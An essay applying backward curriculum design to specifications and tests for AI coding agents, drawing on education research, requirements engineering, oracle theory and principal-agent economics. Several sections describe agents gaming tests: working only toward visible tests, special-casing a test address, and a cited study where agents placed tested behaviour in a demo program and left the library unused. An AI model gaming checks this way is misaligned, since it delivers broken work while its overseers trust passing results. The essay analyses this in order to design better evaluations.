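# Backward design for specifying the work of AI coding agents

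## Backward design and the task of specifying work for a coding agent

Backward design is a method of planning courses. The planner first decides what students should understand or be able to do at the end, then what would count as evidence that they have learned it, and only then which lessons to teach. Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, two American specialists in curriculum and assessment, gave the method its best-known form in the 1990s.

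People who give work to coding agents face a similar planning problem. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help. People have to tell it what to produce and judge the result. Writing down the desired result and the evidence that would show it has been achieved, before planning the work, may make the output easier to check. It may also lead the agent to produce something that passes the checks but is useless. Researchers have tested parts of this order on agents, such as writing tests before code, but no published trial appears to have tested all three stages together.

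### The three stages

*Understanding by Design* (Wiggins and McTighe, 1998) explains backward design through an invented teacher, Bob James, who is planning a three-week unit on nutrition for ten- and eleven-year-olds.

In stage 1, James identifies the desired result. He starts from three state health standards, which cover the concepts of nutrition, the elements of a balanced diet and the pupils' own eating patterns. He reduces these to one aim, which is for pupils to use their understanding of nutrition to plan a balanced diet for themselves and others. He also wants pupils to stop believing that healthy food must taste bad.

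In stage 2 he determines acceptable evidence. He has previously used a quiz or two, a project and a multiple-choice test, and he admits that he tends "to test what is easy to test". He now looks for a task that would show directly whether pupils have met the aim. In the task he chooses, the director of an outdoor centre has asked for a menu for the class's three-day trip, with three meals and three snacks a day. The pupils use the food pyramid and packet labels to plan a menu that is both tasty and balanced. In a second project they analyse a family's diet over a week. Quizzes cover the food groups, and a test covers the health problems that a poor diet causes.

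James plans activities only in stage 3. He works out what the pupils need to know for the menu (food groups, nutrients, how to read a label, how to scale a recipe) and then picks his materials: a pamphlet, a video, a visit from the local hospital's nutritionist, and the useful parts of the textbook.

The second stage is unusual because many teachers write the test after they have taught the unit. McTighe told Catlin Tucker on her podcast (2026) that he considers this stage the heart of planning, because the planner has to think like an assessor before thinking like a teacher. The planner should also look for more than one piece of evidence, so a single good menu would not be enough to show understanding. *Understanding by Design* (1997), a report by ASCD, the American educators' association that published the book, quotes Wiggins telling an audience to presume a pupil innocent of understanding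 "until proven guilty by a preponderance of the evidence".

Wiggins and McTighe aimed the method at two habits of traditional planning, which the second edition of *Understanding by Design* (2005) calls the "twin sins". One is planning around activities. Their example is a harvest-time unit on apples, full of enjoyable things to do, from which pupils take no lasting idea. The other is planning to cover the textbook, as when a history teacher rushes through the remaining chapters in the last quarter of the year whether or not anyone is following. A teacher with either habit starts with materials and hopes that pupils will learn from them.

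Planners almost never work through the three stages in order, according to Third Bit's *A Lesson Design Process*, a chapter by the programmer and teacher Greg Wilson. Writing a test question, for example, may change their minds about what to teach. Wilson advises leaving the notes in the proper order anyway, so that whoever takes over the lesson can retrace the reasoning.

### Tyler's precedent

Wiggins and McTighe claimed little novelty for the idea. They quote Ralph Tyler, a professor of education at the University of Chicago, who argued in 1949 that objectives should supply the criteria for the materials, content, teaching and examinations. Tyler built his book *Basic Principles of Curriculum and Instruction* on four questions, which ASCD's *Books of the Century* (2000) lists. What purposes should the school have? What experiences will lead to them? How can teachers organise those experiences?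 How can anyone tell whether the school has met its purposes? Backward design moves the last question, about evidence, to second place.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Tyler had come to curriculum from testing. Wraga (2017), in *Understanding the Tyler rationale*, traces the four questions back to a ten-step procedure for constructing achievement tests that Tyler published in 1931. While working on the Eight-Year Study, which freed about thirty American high schools from college entrance requirements, Tyler developed the procedure into a method of evaluation and, in 1936, into a method of planning courses. By Tyler's account, the schools had been getting more help from the evaluation staff than from the curriculum staff, so he sketched a scheme for the curriculum staff on a napkin over lunch.

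Wraga also describes what Tyler saw in the late 1920s, when he ran the state testing programme in North Carolina. Black and poor white pupils who had no prospect of going to college were memorising Latin to score well on a Latin test. Tyler concluded that the objectives behind the test were irrelevant. The test may have measured Latin perfectly well, but better evidence would not have fixed the choice of objectives, which backward design would later place in stage 1.

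Tyler's critics, led by Herbert Kliebard in 1970, accused him of treating schooling as a production process that turns children into products. Wraga thinks this misreads Tyler. Either way, the criticism mostly doesn't apply to planning software, because software is a product.

### The two-question test

Fixing the evidence early does harm if the evidence is bad, because every later decision then serves the wrong goal. Wiggins described a check for this in a post for Authentic Education, his consultancy, with a story from a workshop in Virginia.

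A teacher wanted to turn a favourite activity into an assessment. Her goal came from the state standards for fifth grade: pupils should understand the causes and effects of the Civil War, including its economic, political and social history. In the activity each pupil built a diorama of the battle that he or she thought most important, then stood beside it as a museum guide and answered other pupils' questions. Wiggins declined to give a verdict. He put two questions on the projector and let her judge for herself:

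1. Could pupils do the task very well and still not have met the goal?
2. Could pupils do the task badly and still give plenty of other evidence that they had met it?

If the answer to either is yes, the task is probably invalid for that goal. The teacher saw the problem at once, since a battle is a single event and a child can build a splendid model of one without any idea of why the war began. Wiggins then asks which goals the task could validly assess, and how the teacher might save its core for the original goal. His revised task keeps the museum format, but pupils propose a timeline of the whole war with sample exhibits and explain their choices.

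The second question reveals a different fault. Wiggins imagines a teacher who tests whether nine-year-olds can write by assigning an essay on the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Hardly anyone could do it well without writing well, so the task mostly passes the first question. But many good young writers would do it badly because they know nothing about central banking.

Both questions rest on a particular idea of validity, which Wiggins explains in an earlier post for Authentic Education. Validity is a property of the inference someone draws from the answers, not of the test question itself. "2 + 5 = ?" is a fine way to find out whether a child knows that sum, but a poor way to find out whether the child can add one-digit numbers in general, because it is easy and involves no carrying. Wiggins compares two short quizzes. One has four sums, all with totals of nine or less. The other keeps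 two of those and adds 7 + 8 and 6 + 9. Fewer children will get full marks on the second quiz, and the marks will be better evidence of whether they can add one-digit numbers in general.

He called the check "quick-n-dirty", and he held that only the pattern of results over time can fully establish validity, which is why test-makers try questions out first. He also wanted colleagues to review one another's assessments. ASCD's *Practicing What We Preach in Designing Authentic Assessments* describes the design standards and peer review that his centre in Princeton applied to every proposed test.

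Short versions of backward design tend to leave this part out. In Wilson's seven-step version, the planner never asks whether the final assessment measures the goal. Jay McTighe's *UbD Unit Design Standards 2.0* (2024), a two-page checklist for finished units, comes closer because it includes evidence for every stage 1 outcome and alignment of all three stages, but it omits the two questions. The teacher who believed that the dioramas showed understanding could have honestly ticked both items.

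Gestwicki (2014), in *The Validity of the CS222 Final Project*, applied the test to a software project within days of reading Wiggins's post. In his university programming course, teams of three or four spent nine weeks on a program of their own devising. His milestone rubric gave 12 of its 18 points to clean code and the rest to version control and project configuration. He judged the project valid because he thought no team could do a great job without meeting the goal "as measured by the rubric", and because in about three years he had never seen well-designed code that failed to do what the team wanted. The first reason is close to circular, because the test is meant to check whether the rubric measures the goal. His more useful observation is that most teams ignored the published rubric, defined the task for themselves and put their effort into making the program run.

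In the same literature, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for the result somebody wants. Wiggins (1990), in *The Case for Authentic Assessment*, complained that traditional tests rely on proxy items instead of examining the performance itself, though he later granted that some proxies work. Vocabulary questions predict reading ability well because people pick up large vocabularies by reading. Proxy satisfaction means meeting the measure without producing the result it stands for, either deliberately or through incompetence. Examples include a pupil who crams a word list for a vocabulary test and a team that wins a prize for its diorama without learning what the project was meant to teach.

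### What a coding agent does

A coding agent consists of a language model, which chooses the next action, and a harness, the ordinary software that carries out the action and returns the result. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, list as a common misunderstanding the belief that the model runs its tools directly. In a typical session, a person starts the agent in the project's folder and states the outcome they want. The model requests a file, and the harness supplies it. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness makes the edit and runs the program. If the program returns an error, the model tries again. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the freedom to call tools, make changes and adapt to intermediate results makes agents useful but also harder to evaluate.

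The *Spec-Driven Development Crash Course* from PIAIC, a Pakistani training programme, cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions. In those sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to build, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to build it.

The "what" goes into a specification, a statement of what the finished work must do and must not do. SE-ML's *Specification-Driven Development*, a guide from a project on software engineering for machine learning, divides a specification into five parts:

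- the goal, or what should be true at the end;
- constraints, such as a ban on changing the database;
- context, for instance that the system is old and runs on an outdated version of a language;
- acceptance criteria, the conditions for calling the work complete;
- what is out of scope.

SE-ML considers the effort worthwhile because agents carry out literal instructions well but do not reliably guess unstated constraints. Developers who write their own code know what they intend it to do, but delegation separates the person with the intention from the agent writing the code. The guide therefore recommends describing the end state and leaving the steps to the agent. An outcome-first specification goes a little further by putting both the result and the evidence for it before any plan. More text is not always safer, though. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* warns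 that as old plans, comments and criteria accumulate, it becomes less clear which are still instructions.

### How people judge the result

Suppose a shop wants its website to accept discount codes. An acceptance criterion is a condition, often a single example, that the work must meet to be accepted, such as "a £120 order with a 10% code costs £108". An invariant is a property that must hold in every valid run of the program, not only in listed examples, such as "no code takes the total below zero or above the undiscounted price". *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, which describes one format for specifications, lists invariants under "safeguards", alongside performance limits and security rules.

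A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. Visible tests are those that the agent can run, or whose results it sees, while it works. Hidden tests are kept back and used only to judge the finished work. If the £120 order is the visible test, a hidden one might be a £40 order, which should come to £36. As in the 2 + 5 example, a program that always returned 108 would pass the visible test and fail the hidden one.

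Schools make the same distinction. Wiggins and McTighe call quiz questions "secure", meaning that pupils do not know them in advance. In performance tasks like the camp menu, however, pupils know the task, the criteria and the standards from the start and work towards them. So in backward design as its inventors taught it, the most important evidence is usually visible to pupils.

Tests cannot settle matters of judgement, such as whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project. For these, people use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a description of what meets each one. Either a person or a second language model can apply a rubric. Samsen Knowledge's *Agent evaluation uses three grader types* summarises Anthropic's view of the choice. Model graders are flexible, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. Human graders set the standard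 and cost the most. For coding agents, Anthropic pairs tests with rubrics for code quality. RAND, the American research institute, has compared five ways of building a model grader, because the alternatives for open-ended work are crude automatic metrics or expensive human graders.

A rubric can be as bad a proxy as a diorama. Microsoft (2026) warns that when a model judges code for a technology it does not know, using vague criteria, it approves code that looks plausible, and the developer gets "great scores, broken code". Asking a model to write the criteria does not help if that model also lacks knowledge of the technology.

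### The stages beside the documents of agent work

Set against the papers that usually accompany an agent's task, the three stages line up fairly well.

| Stage | Nutrition unit | Usual document in agent work | Discount codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Desired result | Pupils can plan a balanced diet for themselves and others | Requirements: goal, constraints, scope | Customers with a valid code pay the right price |
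| 2. Acceptable evidence | Camp menu, diet analysis, quizzes, test | Acceptance tests, invariants, review rubric | £120 becomes £108; the total never falls below zero; hidden cases |
| 3. Activities | Lessons on labels and recipes, nutritionist's visit | Task plan: steps, files to change, order of work | Add a box at checkout, write the calculation, update the receipt |

This three-way comparison is original, though other writers have made parts of it. Wilson likens backward design to test-driven development, in which a program's tests are written before the program, but he is discussing lessons. *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (2026) is closer. It cites backward design for its first phase, in which the person writes briefing documents that begin with outcomes rather than features. Its second phase moves to a design document covering screens, data flows and quality standards, with no separate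 step for deciding on evidence. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) supplies that step by applying a different method, one for designing assessments, to writing prompts. It argues that users must know what they want, what evidence would show the output to be adequate, and how the prompt connects the two. Its experiments concern essay scoring, not code.

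The parallel is weakest in the third row, because a teacher plans the lessons, whereas an agent often writes its own task plan and the person may only approve it. The second row also differs, because a teacher can't observe a pupil's understanding directly and has to infer it from performances, but a reviewer can read the code if there is time.

None of the usual documents has a place for the two-question test, and an example specification for a login button in SE-ML's guide shows what the test would add. The goal is that users can begin logging in from any page. The criteria are that the button is visible in the header, that clicking it starts the login, that a loading state appears, that errors show up in the existing message system, and that all existing tests pass. An agent could meet all of these criteria and still miss the goal if some pages have no header, because none of the criteria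 mentions "any page". It could also reach the goal but fail the criteria if an old test checks the exact contents of the header, which now holds one more button. The specification also forbids modifying the header's layout, and a strict reader might think the new button breaks that constraint. Adding a criterion that a signed-out visitor can start logging in from every page would close the first gap. To close the second, a person has to decide which of the old tests still describe behavior that anybody wants.

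## The theoretical case for and against starting from the outcome

Resetting a password by email is a small enough job to show in detail how stating the result first can help and how it can go wrong.

### A password reset planned backwards

Someone planning forwards might tell an agent to add a "Forgot your password?" page that emails the user a link. The agent could build this mechanism exactly as described without anyone having said what it is for.

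Someone planning backwards starts with the result, which is that the account's owner regains access and nobody else gets in. The forward version did not include the requirement to keep others out.

The next step is to choose the evidence. Suppose the site has two test customers, Ann and Bob, and a developer proposes five tests. The table applies Wiggins's two questions to each test.

| Proposed test | Could bad code pass? | Could good code fail? |
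|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann asks for a reset, opens the link in the email, sets a new password and logs in | Yes, if strangers can guess the links | Hardly |
| 2. Ann opens the same link again after changing her password, and the site refuses it | Yes, if unused links work for ever | Hardly |
| 3. Ann waits an hour before opening a link, and the site refuses it | Yes, if Ann's link also opens Bob's account | Yes, if a two-hour limit would be safe enough |
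| 4. Ann edits her link so that it names Bob's account, and the site refuses it | Yes, if the links are predictable | Hardly |
| 5. Someone enters an address that has no account, and the page replies "No such customer" | Yes, since the reply has no bearing on who gets in | Yes, if the code protects customers' privacy |

Suppose the agent writes code that puts the customer's account number at the end of each password-reset link. The code passes Test 1 because the message arrives, the link opens and the new password works. But the holder of account 1041 can change the last digit of the link and set a new password for account 1042, so the code achieves only half of the intended result.

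Test 5 has the opposite fault, because it fails a careful program. Such a program gives the same reply whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that strangers can't find out who has an account by typing in addresses. To pass the test, an agent would have to make the program worse.

When a program has to pass every test, the first question applies to the whole set, because bad code is accepted only if it passes all the tests. The second question applies to each test separately, because a single unfair test is enough to reject good code. Here test 4 catches the account-number links that test 1 let through, but a program whose links are less obvious and still predictable could pass all of the first four tests.

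Planning the work comes last, after the result and the tests. The agent's code will generate a long random string, or token, and store it with the account and the time. It will put the token in a link, send the link to the registered address, check the stored details when someone opens the link, and delete the token after use. The developer can also see from the result, but not from the mechanism, that the program should log out every device on the account. Otherwise, a thief who is already logged in would keep access after the owner's reset. None of the five tests covers this, so the developer has to go back to the second stage and write another.

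### What has to be true besides the specification

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, worked out the logic behind such gaps in the 1990s. In her summary of their 1997 paper on the "dark corners" of requirements engineering, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Their framework has three parts:

- R, the requirement, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the world.
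- W, the domain assumptions, are facts about the world that hold whatever the software does.
- S, the specification, describes what the software does at its boundary with the world, where it receives clicks and sends messages.

The work of specifying is complete when W, S ⊢ R, which means that R follows from W and S with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses E instead of W for the assumptions, and some teachers use D.

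The lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrate the formula with a traffic light. S guarantees that crossing roads never have a green light at the same time. R is that crossing cars do not collide. S alone does not ensure R, because a driver may ignore a red light. The argument must also assume that drivers obey the law and that their cars work.

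For the password reset, R is that the owner regains access and nobody else does. S might be: "When someone requests a reset for a registered address, send an unguessable token to that address. Let whoever returns the token within an hour set a new password, once." To get from S to R, the developer needs at least three assumptions:

1. Only the owner reads mail sent to the registered address.
2. The message arrives within the hour.
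3. Nothing uses up the link before the owner opens it.

Any of these assumptions can be false. A couple may share a mailbox, or an employer may take over the address of someone who has left. Some companies' security software opens every link in incoming mail to check it, and if opening a link counts as using it, the link no longer works when the owner tries it. In each case the program meets S but R still fails. Jackson attributes such failures to errors in the requirements rather than the programming.

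Software alone cannot prevent some of these failures. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment registers which buttons are pressed but not who pressed them, so no control software could cancel the right request. A website has the same limitation, because it receives an address and a token but cannot detect who sent them. To check more reliably that the user is "the owner", the site would have to change what it can detect, for instance by also sending a code to the owner's phone.

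Godfrey and colleagues advise developers to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. A recipe site's operator may reasonably accept the risk of shared mailboxes, but a bank should not.

This is the best theoretical argument for starting from the outcome. A specification that begins with "email the user a link" contains only S, so nobody has a reason to ask what else must be true. Writing R separately exposes the missing assumptions. But someone still has to know the relevant facts. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field. A language model's training may cover the general fact that security software opens links, but somebody has to supply the fact that this shop's customers tend to share mailboxes.

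A second gap lies between S and the tests. S covers every token, every account and every moment, but a set of tests is finite. A site with a million customers has almost a trillion ways of combining one customer's link with another customer's account, and test 4 tries one of them. The gap would narrow if the agent tried thousands of random pairs, or if a reviewer read the code and concluded that it always compares the token with the account.

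Neither would narrow the first gap, because automated tests usually assume that W is true. The test program reads Ann's message from a dummy mailbox that nobody else can open, so assumption 1 holds during the test whether or not it holds in real use. Evidence about R has to come from the world, for example from a trial with real customers or reports of stolen accounts. If all the evidence for an outcome-first specification comes from automated tests, the work is therefore being checked against S instead of R without anyone noticing.

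### The oracle problem

Even a tester who could try every input would need to know the correct behaviour for each one. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of obtaining one is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to 1978. It notes that researchers have spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of this work shows whether the outputs are right.

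The reset token is an awkward case because nobody can work out what the next token should be, the way they could work out the price of a discounted order. The program is right only if the token is impossible to predict.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by the kind of oracle they dealt with. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, which check behaviour against a formal specification, such as a rule that a token more than an hour old must not work. Another 245 concerned derived oracles, which are based on other sources, such as an earlier version of the program or a relationship between two runs. For instance, two requests in a row should produce different tokens. Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, catch obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person has to judge.

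None of the automatic kinds of check can show whether the token is unpredictable. A program that adds one to the previous token will always produce a different one, but an attacker could predict them all. A reviewer has to look at how the code generates the token.

Barr and colleagues also define two properties that correspond closely to Wiggins's two questions. Let G be an imaginary oracle that is always right, and D the oracle the tester actually has. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any behaviour a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a) for any a). "Could someone pass without reaching the goal?" is a question about soundness, and "could someone fail despite having reached it?" is about completeness.

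The correspondence is imperfect because an oracle checks one sequence of inputs and outputs, whereas Wiggins asks about a whole assessment. A tester with a sound oracle can still accept a bad program if the program fails only on inputs that nobody tried.

In general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete, so people have to decide whether they would rather reject some correct programs or accept some faulty ones. Strict tests make sense for the password reset, because wrongly rejecting a program wastes an hour of somebody's time, while wrongly accepting one may cause customers to lose their accounts. For a rough prototype, looser tests may be better. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats oracles as rules of thumb that help with a decision and sometimes lead to the wrong one.

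The order of work also matters. If people write the tests after the program, the easiest way to find the expected output is to run the program and copy what it produces. Such a test will catch later changes but not the original mistake. Someone who writes the expected result before any code exists has to get it from somewhere else, ideally from R. But if the agent writes both the tests and the code, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, whichever it writes first, so that the tests pass even though the program is wrong.

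### When the tests direct the effort

Tests can also change the work they measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines a similar problem among employees. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and pupils' speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

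In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. If the measurement contains no error, and the worker does some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C is the worker's personal cost of doing the work. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the amount of effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task when putting one more unit into the measured one. The bonus should equal the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

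Suppose an extra hour is worth £10 whether a teacher spends it drilling basic skills or teaching pupils to reason. If each extra hour of drill takes half an hour from reasoning, the best bonus for an hour of drill is £5. If it takes a full hour, the best bonus is zero. But if drill makes reasoning easier to teach, so that more drill also leads to more time on reasoning, the best bonus is more than £10.

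Holmström and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality will shift all of the builder's effort from the details to finishing on time, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee.

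A worker may also be able to raise the measure by doing something worthless, as Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its branch managers to meet sales goals. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. The equivalent in the password example would be a program that recognises Ann's test address and returns whatever the test expects.

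An invented example shows how much damage an agent can do by working only towards the tests. A specification contains 20 equally important requirements, and the tests cover 12 of them. One agent treats all 20 alike, and its program, A, meets each with a probability of 0.9. Another agent works only towards the tests. Its program, B, always meets the 12 tested requirements but meets each of the other eight with a probability of only 0.2.

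| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected test score | 90% | 100% |
| Expected true score, over all 20 requirements | 90% | (12 + 8 × 0.2) / 20 = 68% |
| Chance of passing all 12 tests | 28% | 100% |
| Chance of passing hidden tests of two other requirements | 81% | 4% |

The last two rows assume that meeting one requirement does not affect the chance of meeting another. A person who judges by the test score will choose B. A person who insists on a perfect score will also reject A nearly three times out of four. At these probabilities, the visible tests would have to cover 18 of the 20 requirements before B was as good as A on average. Two hidden tests would expose B almost every time.

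The probabilities are made up, though researchers have measured real gaps between visible and hidden test scores. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why an agent would behave like B, and the economic model fits coding agents only loosely. They earn no wage, but training resembles a bonus if the developer rewards the model for programs that pass tests, and so does an instruction to keep working until the tests pass and then stop. Neither gives credit for work on an untested requirement.

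The effect of visible tests depends mostly on whether tested and untested work compete, and often they do not. An agent that passes tests 3 and 4 by storing each token with its account and time has also done most of the work needed to handle every other customer correctly. Tested and untested work compete when a shortcut, such as special treatment for Ann's address, is easier than a proper solution. The theory therefore predicts that visible tests will help when the easiest way to pass is to do the job properly, and do harm otherwise. Varying the customers and times between runs makes most shortcuts harder than a proper solution.

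The economists' remedies carry over to some extent. Holmström describes two ways to get more of a quality that is hard to measure. One is to reward it using whatever poor measure exists, and the other is to weaken the reward for everything else. For an agent, that could mean adding a rough rubric for the untested requirements, or no longer treating passing every test as the signal to stop. Holmström and Milgrom add that employers can restrict what workers do, and can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A person could forbid the agent to edit the tests, and give a second agent the sole task of looking for what the tests leave out.

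### Outcomes that nobody can state in advance

Some critics object to fixing the outcome first. Elliot Eisner, an American professor of art and education, argued in 1967 that objectives can hinder learning as well as help it, according to *Educational objectives* (2008), a reader's summary of his essay. He thought that teaching produces far more outcomes than anyone can list beforehand, and that some are good because they are surprising. He accepted that a mathematics teacher could specify the right answers quite exactly, but a painting teacher could not and would have to judge the work after seeing it. Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum researcher, went further in 1975, arguing that when education introduces pupils to real knowledge, it succeeds to the extent that it makes what they do with that knowledge unpredictable.

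The belief they opposed, that a worthwhile activity must have its objectives assigned ahead of time, has lasted. Poetter (2006), an American curriculum professor who taught from Eisner's work, still saw it as a problem that teachers thought this way.

Software engineers have raised a similar objection. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process*, conclude that nobody will design a real product by deriving the program step by step from a precise statement of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and developers learn many of the important facts only while building.

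With the password reset, for example, the agent may discover halfway through that several customers are registered under one address, so "the owner" of the address doesn't identify a single person. Other problems appear only after launch. Jackson points out that a new system changes its environment, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict, and that W has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running. For example, once customers are used to reset emails, criminals can send them convincing fakes.

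The usual reply is that developers can return to earlier stages and revise them. Parnas and Clements themselves recommend attempting the ideal process and then writing the documents as if it had worked, and Wilson gives lesson planners much the same advice. A developer who finds the shared addresses can rewrite R to say which customer should regain access, add a test, and let the agent continue. Changing the requirements late is easier now than in 1986, when it could mean throwing away months of programmers' work. A developer can now ask an agent for a disposable first version just to find out what the specification lacks.

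Revising the criteria after seeing the finished program is risky, however, because a person may end up fitting them to the program. Good code fails test 5, so removing it is justified. But the agent's failure to get expiry to work is not a reason to remove test 3, unless someone can explain why links that never expire would still keep other people out. Reasons for a change should come from R or from new facts about W, and writing them down lets a reviewer check this.

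Revision also does not fully answer Eisner's point that people recognise some kinds of quality only when they see them. He allowed for a middle case, in which the teacher sets a problem and the criteria for a good solution but leaves the solution open. An outcome-first specification is an assignment of this kind. It suits a password reset better than a computer game, because although "the player enjoys it" is a good result to aim for, most of the evidence will have to come from watching people play.

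### Where the comparison with teaching fails

A course is supposed to change the pupil. If Bob James's class can still plan a balanced diet in ten years, the unit has worked, whether or not he keeps the camp menus. When a coding agent does a task, the customer wants the code itself, and the agent usually has the same abilities afterwards as before.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to build a reusable software library. Some of the agents that could run the tests put the tested behaviour into a demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The paper distinguishes this from teaching to the test, which fails to develop pupils' ability, because the damage here was to what the agents delivered and not to their ability.

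It also weakens the case for showing the evidence to whoever does the work. Pupils who know the camp-menu task in advance will practise planning menus, and they learn to plan menus by practising. An agent that works repeatedly on the five password tests produces a program that passes those five tests. The program may be good, but the repetition does nothing to make it good at anything else. Backward design's preference for open, well-known tasks therefore gives no reason to show an agent every test.

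Test results also mean different things for students and programs. A teacher uses a few questions to sample a lasting ability. A child who does well on Wiggins's harder quiz can very likely do other one-digit sums, because the same skill produces all the answers. A program's test samples its behaviour, which may differ from one input to the next. For example, a single line of code can make the program treat one customer differently from all the others.

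Programs are much easier to examine than pupils. A tester can run ten thousand cases overnight without fatigue or memory of earlier questions affecting the results. A reviewer can read the code and sometimes prove that it behaves correctly for every input, which no teacher can do with a pupil's mind. People checking an agent's work therefore have far less excuse than a teacher for stopping at a handful of passed tests, which they also have less reason to trust.

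The original complaint about planning around activities, as in the apple unit, is also weaker for coding agents. Someone who receives a sound program has less reason to care how many dead ends the agent explored, unless the exploration was expensive or had side effects, such as emailing real customers while testing the reset page.

The comparison with pupils works better for training, where tests change the model because the developer adjusts it according to whether its programs pass. A model rewarded for passing through shortcuts could keep using them when it works for people who never saw the tests.

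## Classroom trials and experiments on planning backwards

Researchers have looked for benefits of planning backwards in two kinds of study. Classroom trials compare classes taught with backward-designed lessons to classes taught with ordinary ones. Planning experiments ask people to plan a single task, either from the end or from the start. The classroom trials cover the whole method but also change many other things. The planning experiments change only the direction of planning, but they leave out the stage in which the planner chooses what evidence will show that the goal has been met.

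### Two trials in Turkish schools

Gürbüz and Yapıcı (2026), in *Understanding by Design (UbD) Model in Mathematics Teaching*, followed 40 seventh-graders in two existing classes of 20 at a state school in Istanbul for a semester. All were Gürbüz's own pupils. One class had maths lessons from seven units planned in the three stages. The other had the school's usual lessons, with direct explanation, textbook practice and routine exercises.

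Both classes took a 20-question multiple-choice test before and after the teaching. They started level, but the backward-design class did better at the end, with an effect size of r = 0.47. A randomly chosen pupil from that class would outscore one from the other class about 78% of the time. Gürbüz and Yapıcı call this measure "learning retention", but pupils took the final test when the teaching ended, so it can't show what they remembered months later.

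The effects on creativity were even larger. Every pupil in the backward-design class outscored every pupil in the control class on the verbal part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (r = 0.85).

Such a clean separation is a reason to examine the control class. All 20 control pupils' creativity scores fell over the semester, on both the verbal and drawing parts. In maths, 11 pupils improved, eight got worse and one stayed the same. Yet the first test covered the whole semester's material, so ordinary teaching should have raised most of their scores, unless the second test was much harder. Gürbüz and Yapıcı report that these pupils lost interest, attended less and handed in careless work late. The trial therefore compares backward design with a class that was going badly.

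The lessons also differed in much more than the order of planning. In the unit on polygons, the backward-design class held structured debates, made Cubist pictures out of polygons, and redrew the world map so that every country had straight borders. Gürbüz chose games and open-ended tasks to develop creative thinking. But a teacher could come up with the map task while planning forwards, or plan backwards and settle on textbook exercises. Gürbüz and Yapıcı see "a clear cause-effect relationship" between the teaching and the gains. Even if they are right about the lessons as a whole, nobody can tell how much the planning order contributed.

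In *Investigation of the Effects of Understanding by Design Model*, Erdağı and Dündar (2024) studied 41 fourth-graders at a private school in Ankara during a five-week social studies unit. The 22 pupils in the backward-design class went from 50% to 87% on a 20-question test, while the 19 in the control class also improved, from 58% to 74%. The class a pupil was in accounted for 39% of the variation in gains (η² = 0.393).

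Erdağı and Dündar also found differences of 1.00 standard deviations on a problem-solving scale and 1.67 on a scale of cooperative work. Pupils took those two scales only at the end, so the classes may have differed from the beginning. One of the researchers taught both classes, which rules out a difference between two teachers, but that researcher knew which class had the new method. Erdağı and Dündar suggest that the group work common in such units may explain the gain in cooperation, and a teacher can organise group work without planning backwards.

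Each trial had only one class per method. Erdağı and Dündar say they picked their two classes at random, but neither trial assigned individual pupils at random. A disruptive pupil, or a lesson that is always straight after lunch, can affect everyone in a class, and the analysis would count the result as an effect of the method. Adding more pupils to the same two classes would not solve this, so researchers would have to assign many classes at random.

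The researchers in both trials wrote the achievement tests themselves, which raises another doubt. In backward design, teachers plan lessons towards the assessment evidence, so the classes may simply have been better prepared for those particular questions. Research on high-stakes testing has found that scores can rise this way without much learning.

### The evidence list on McTighe's site

Jay McTighe's *Research Studies on Understanding by Design (UbD)*, a list on his website, opens by citing "a large body of empirical research" in schools and universities, which is far more support than two small trials could give.

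A note under the list's main table credits Perplexity Pro, an AI search tool, and gives the date as 29 October 2025. It also includes the prompt, which ends with "Find research studies on the use of the UbD framework." The links in the table carry ChatGPT's referral tag, so a second tool may also have been used. The prompt did not include a request for failed trials or for a judgement of quality. The table's heading describes its ten entries as empirical studies, but the table itself describes one as a conceptual paper, and another is a set of tips for people who design medical courses. The same tips article appears to be listed again in the bibliography under different authors.

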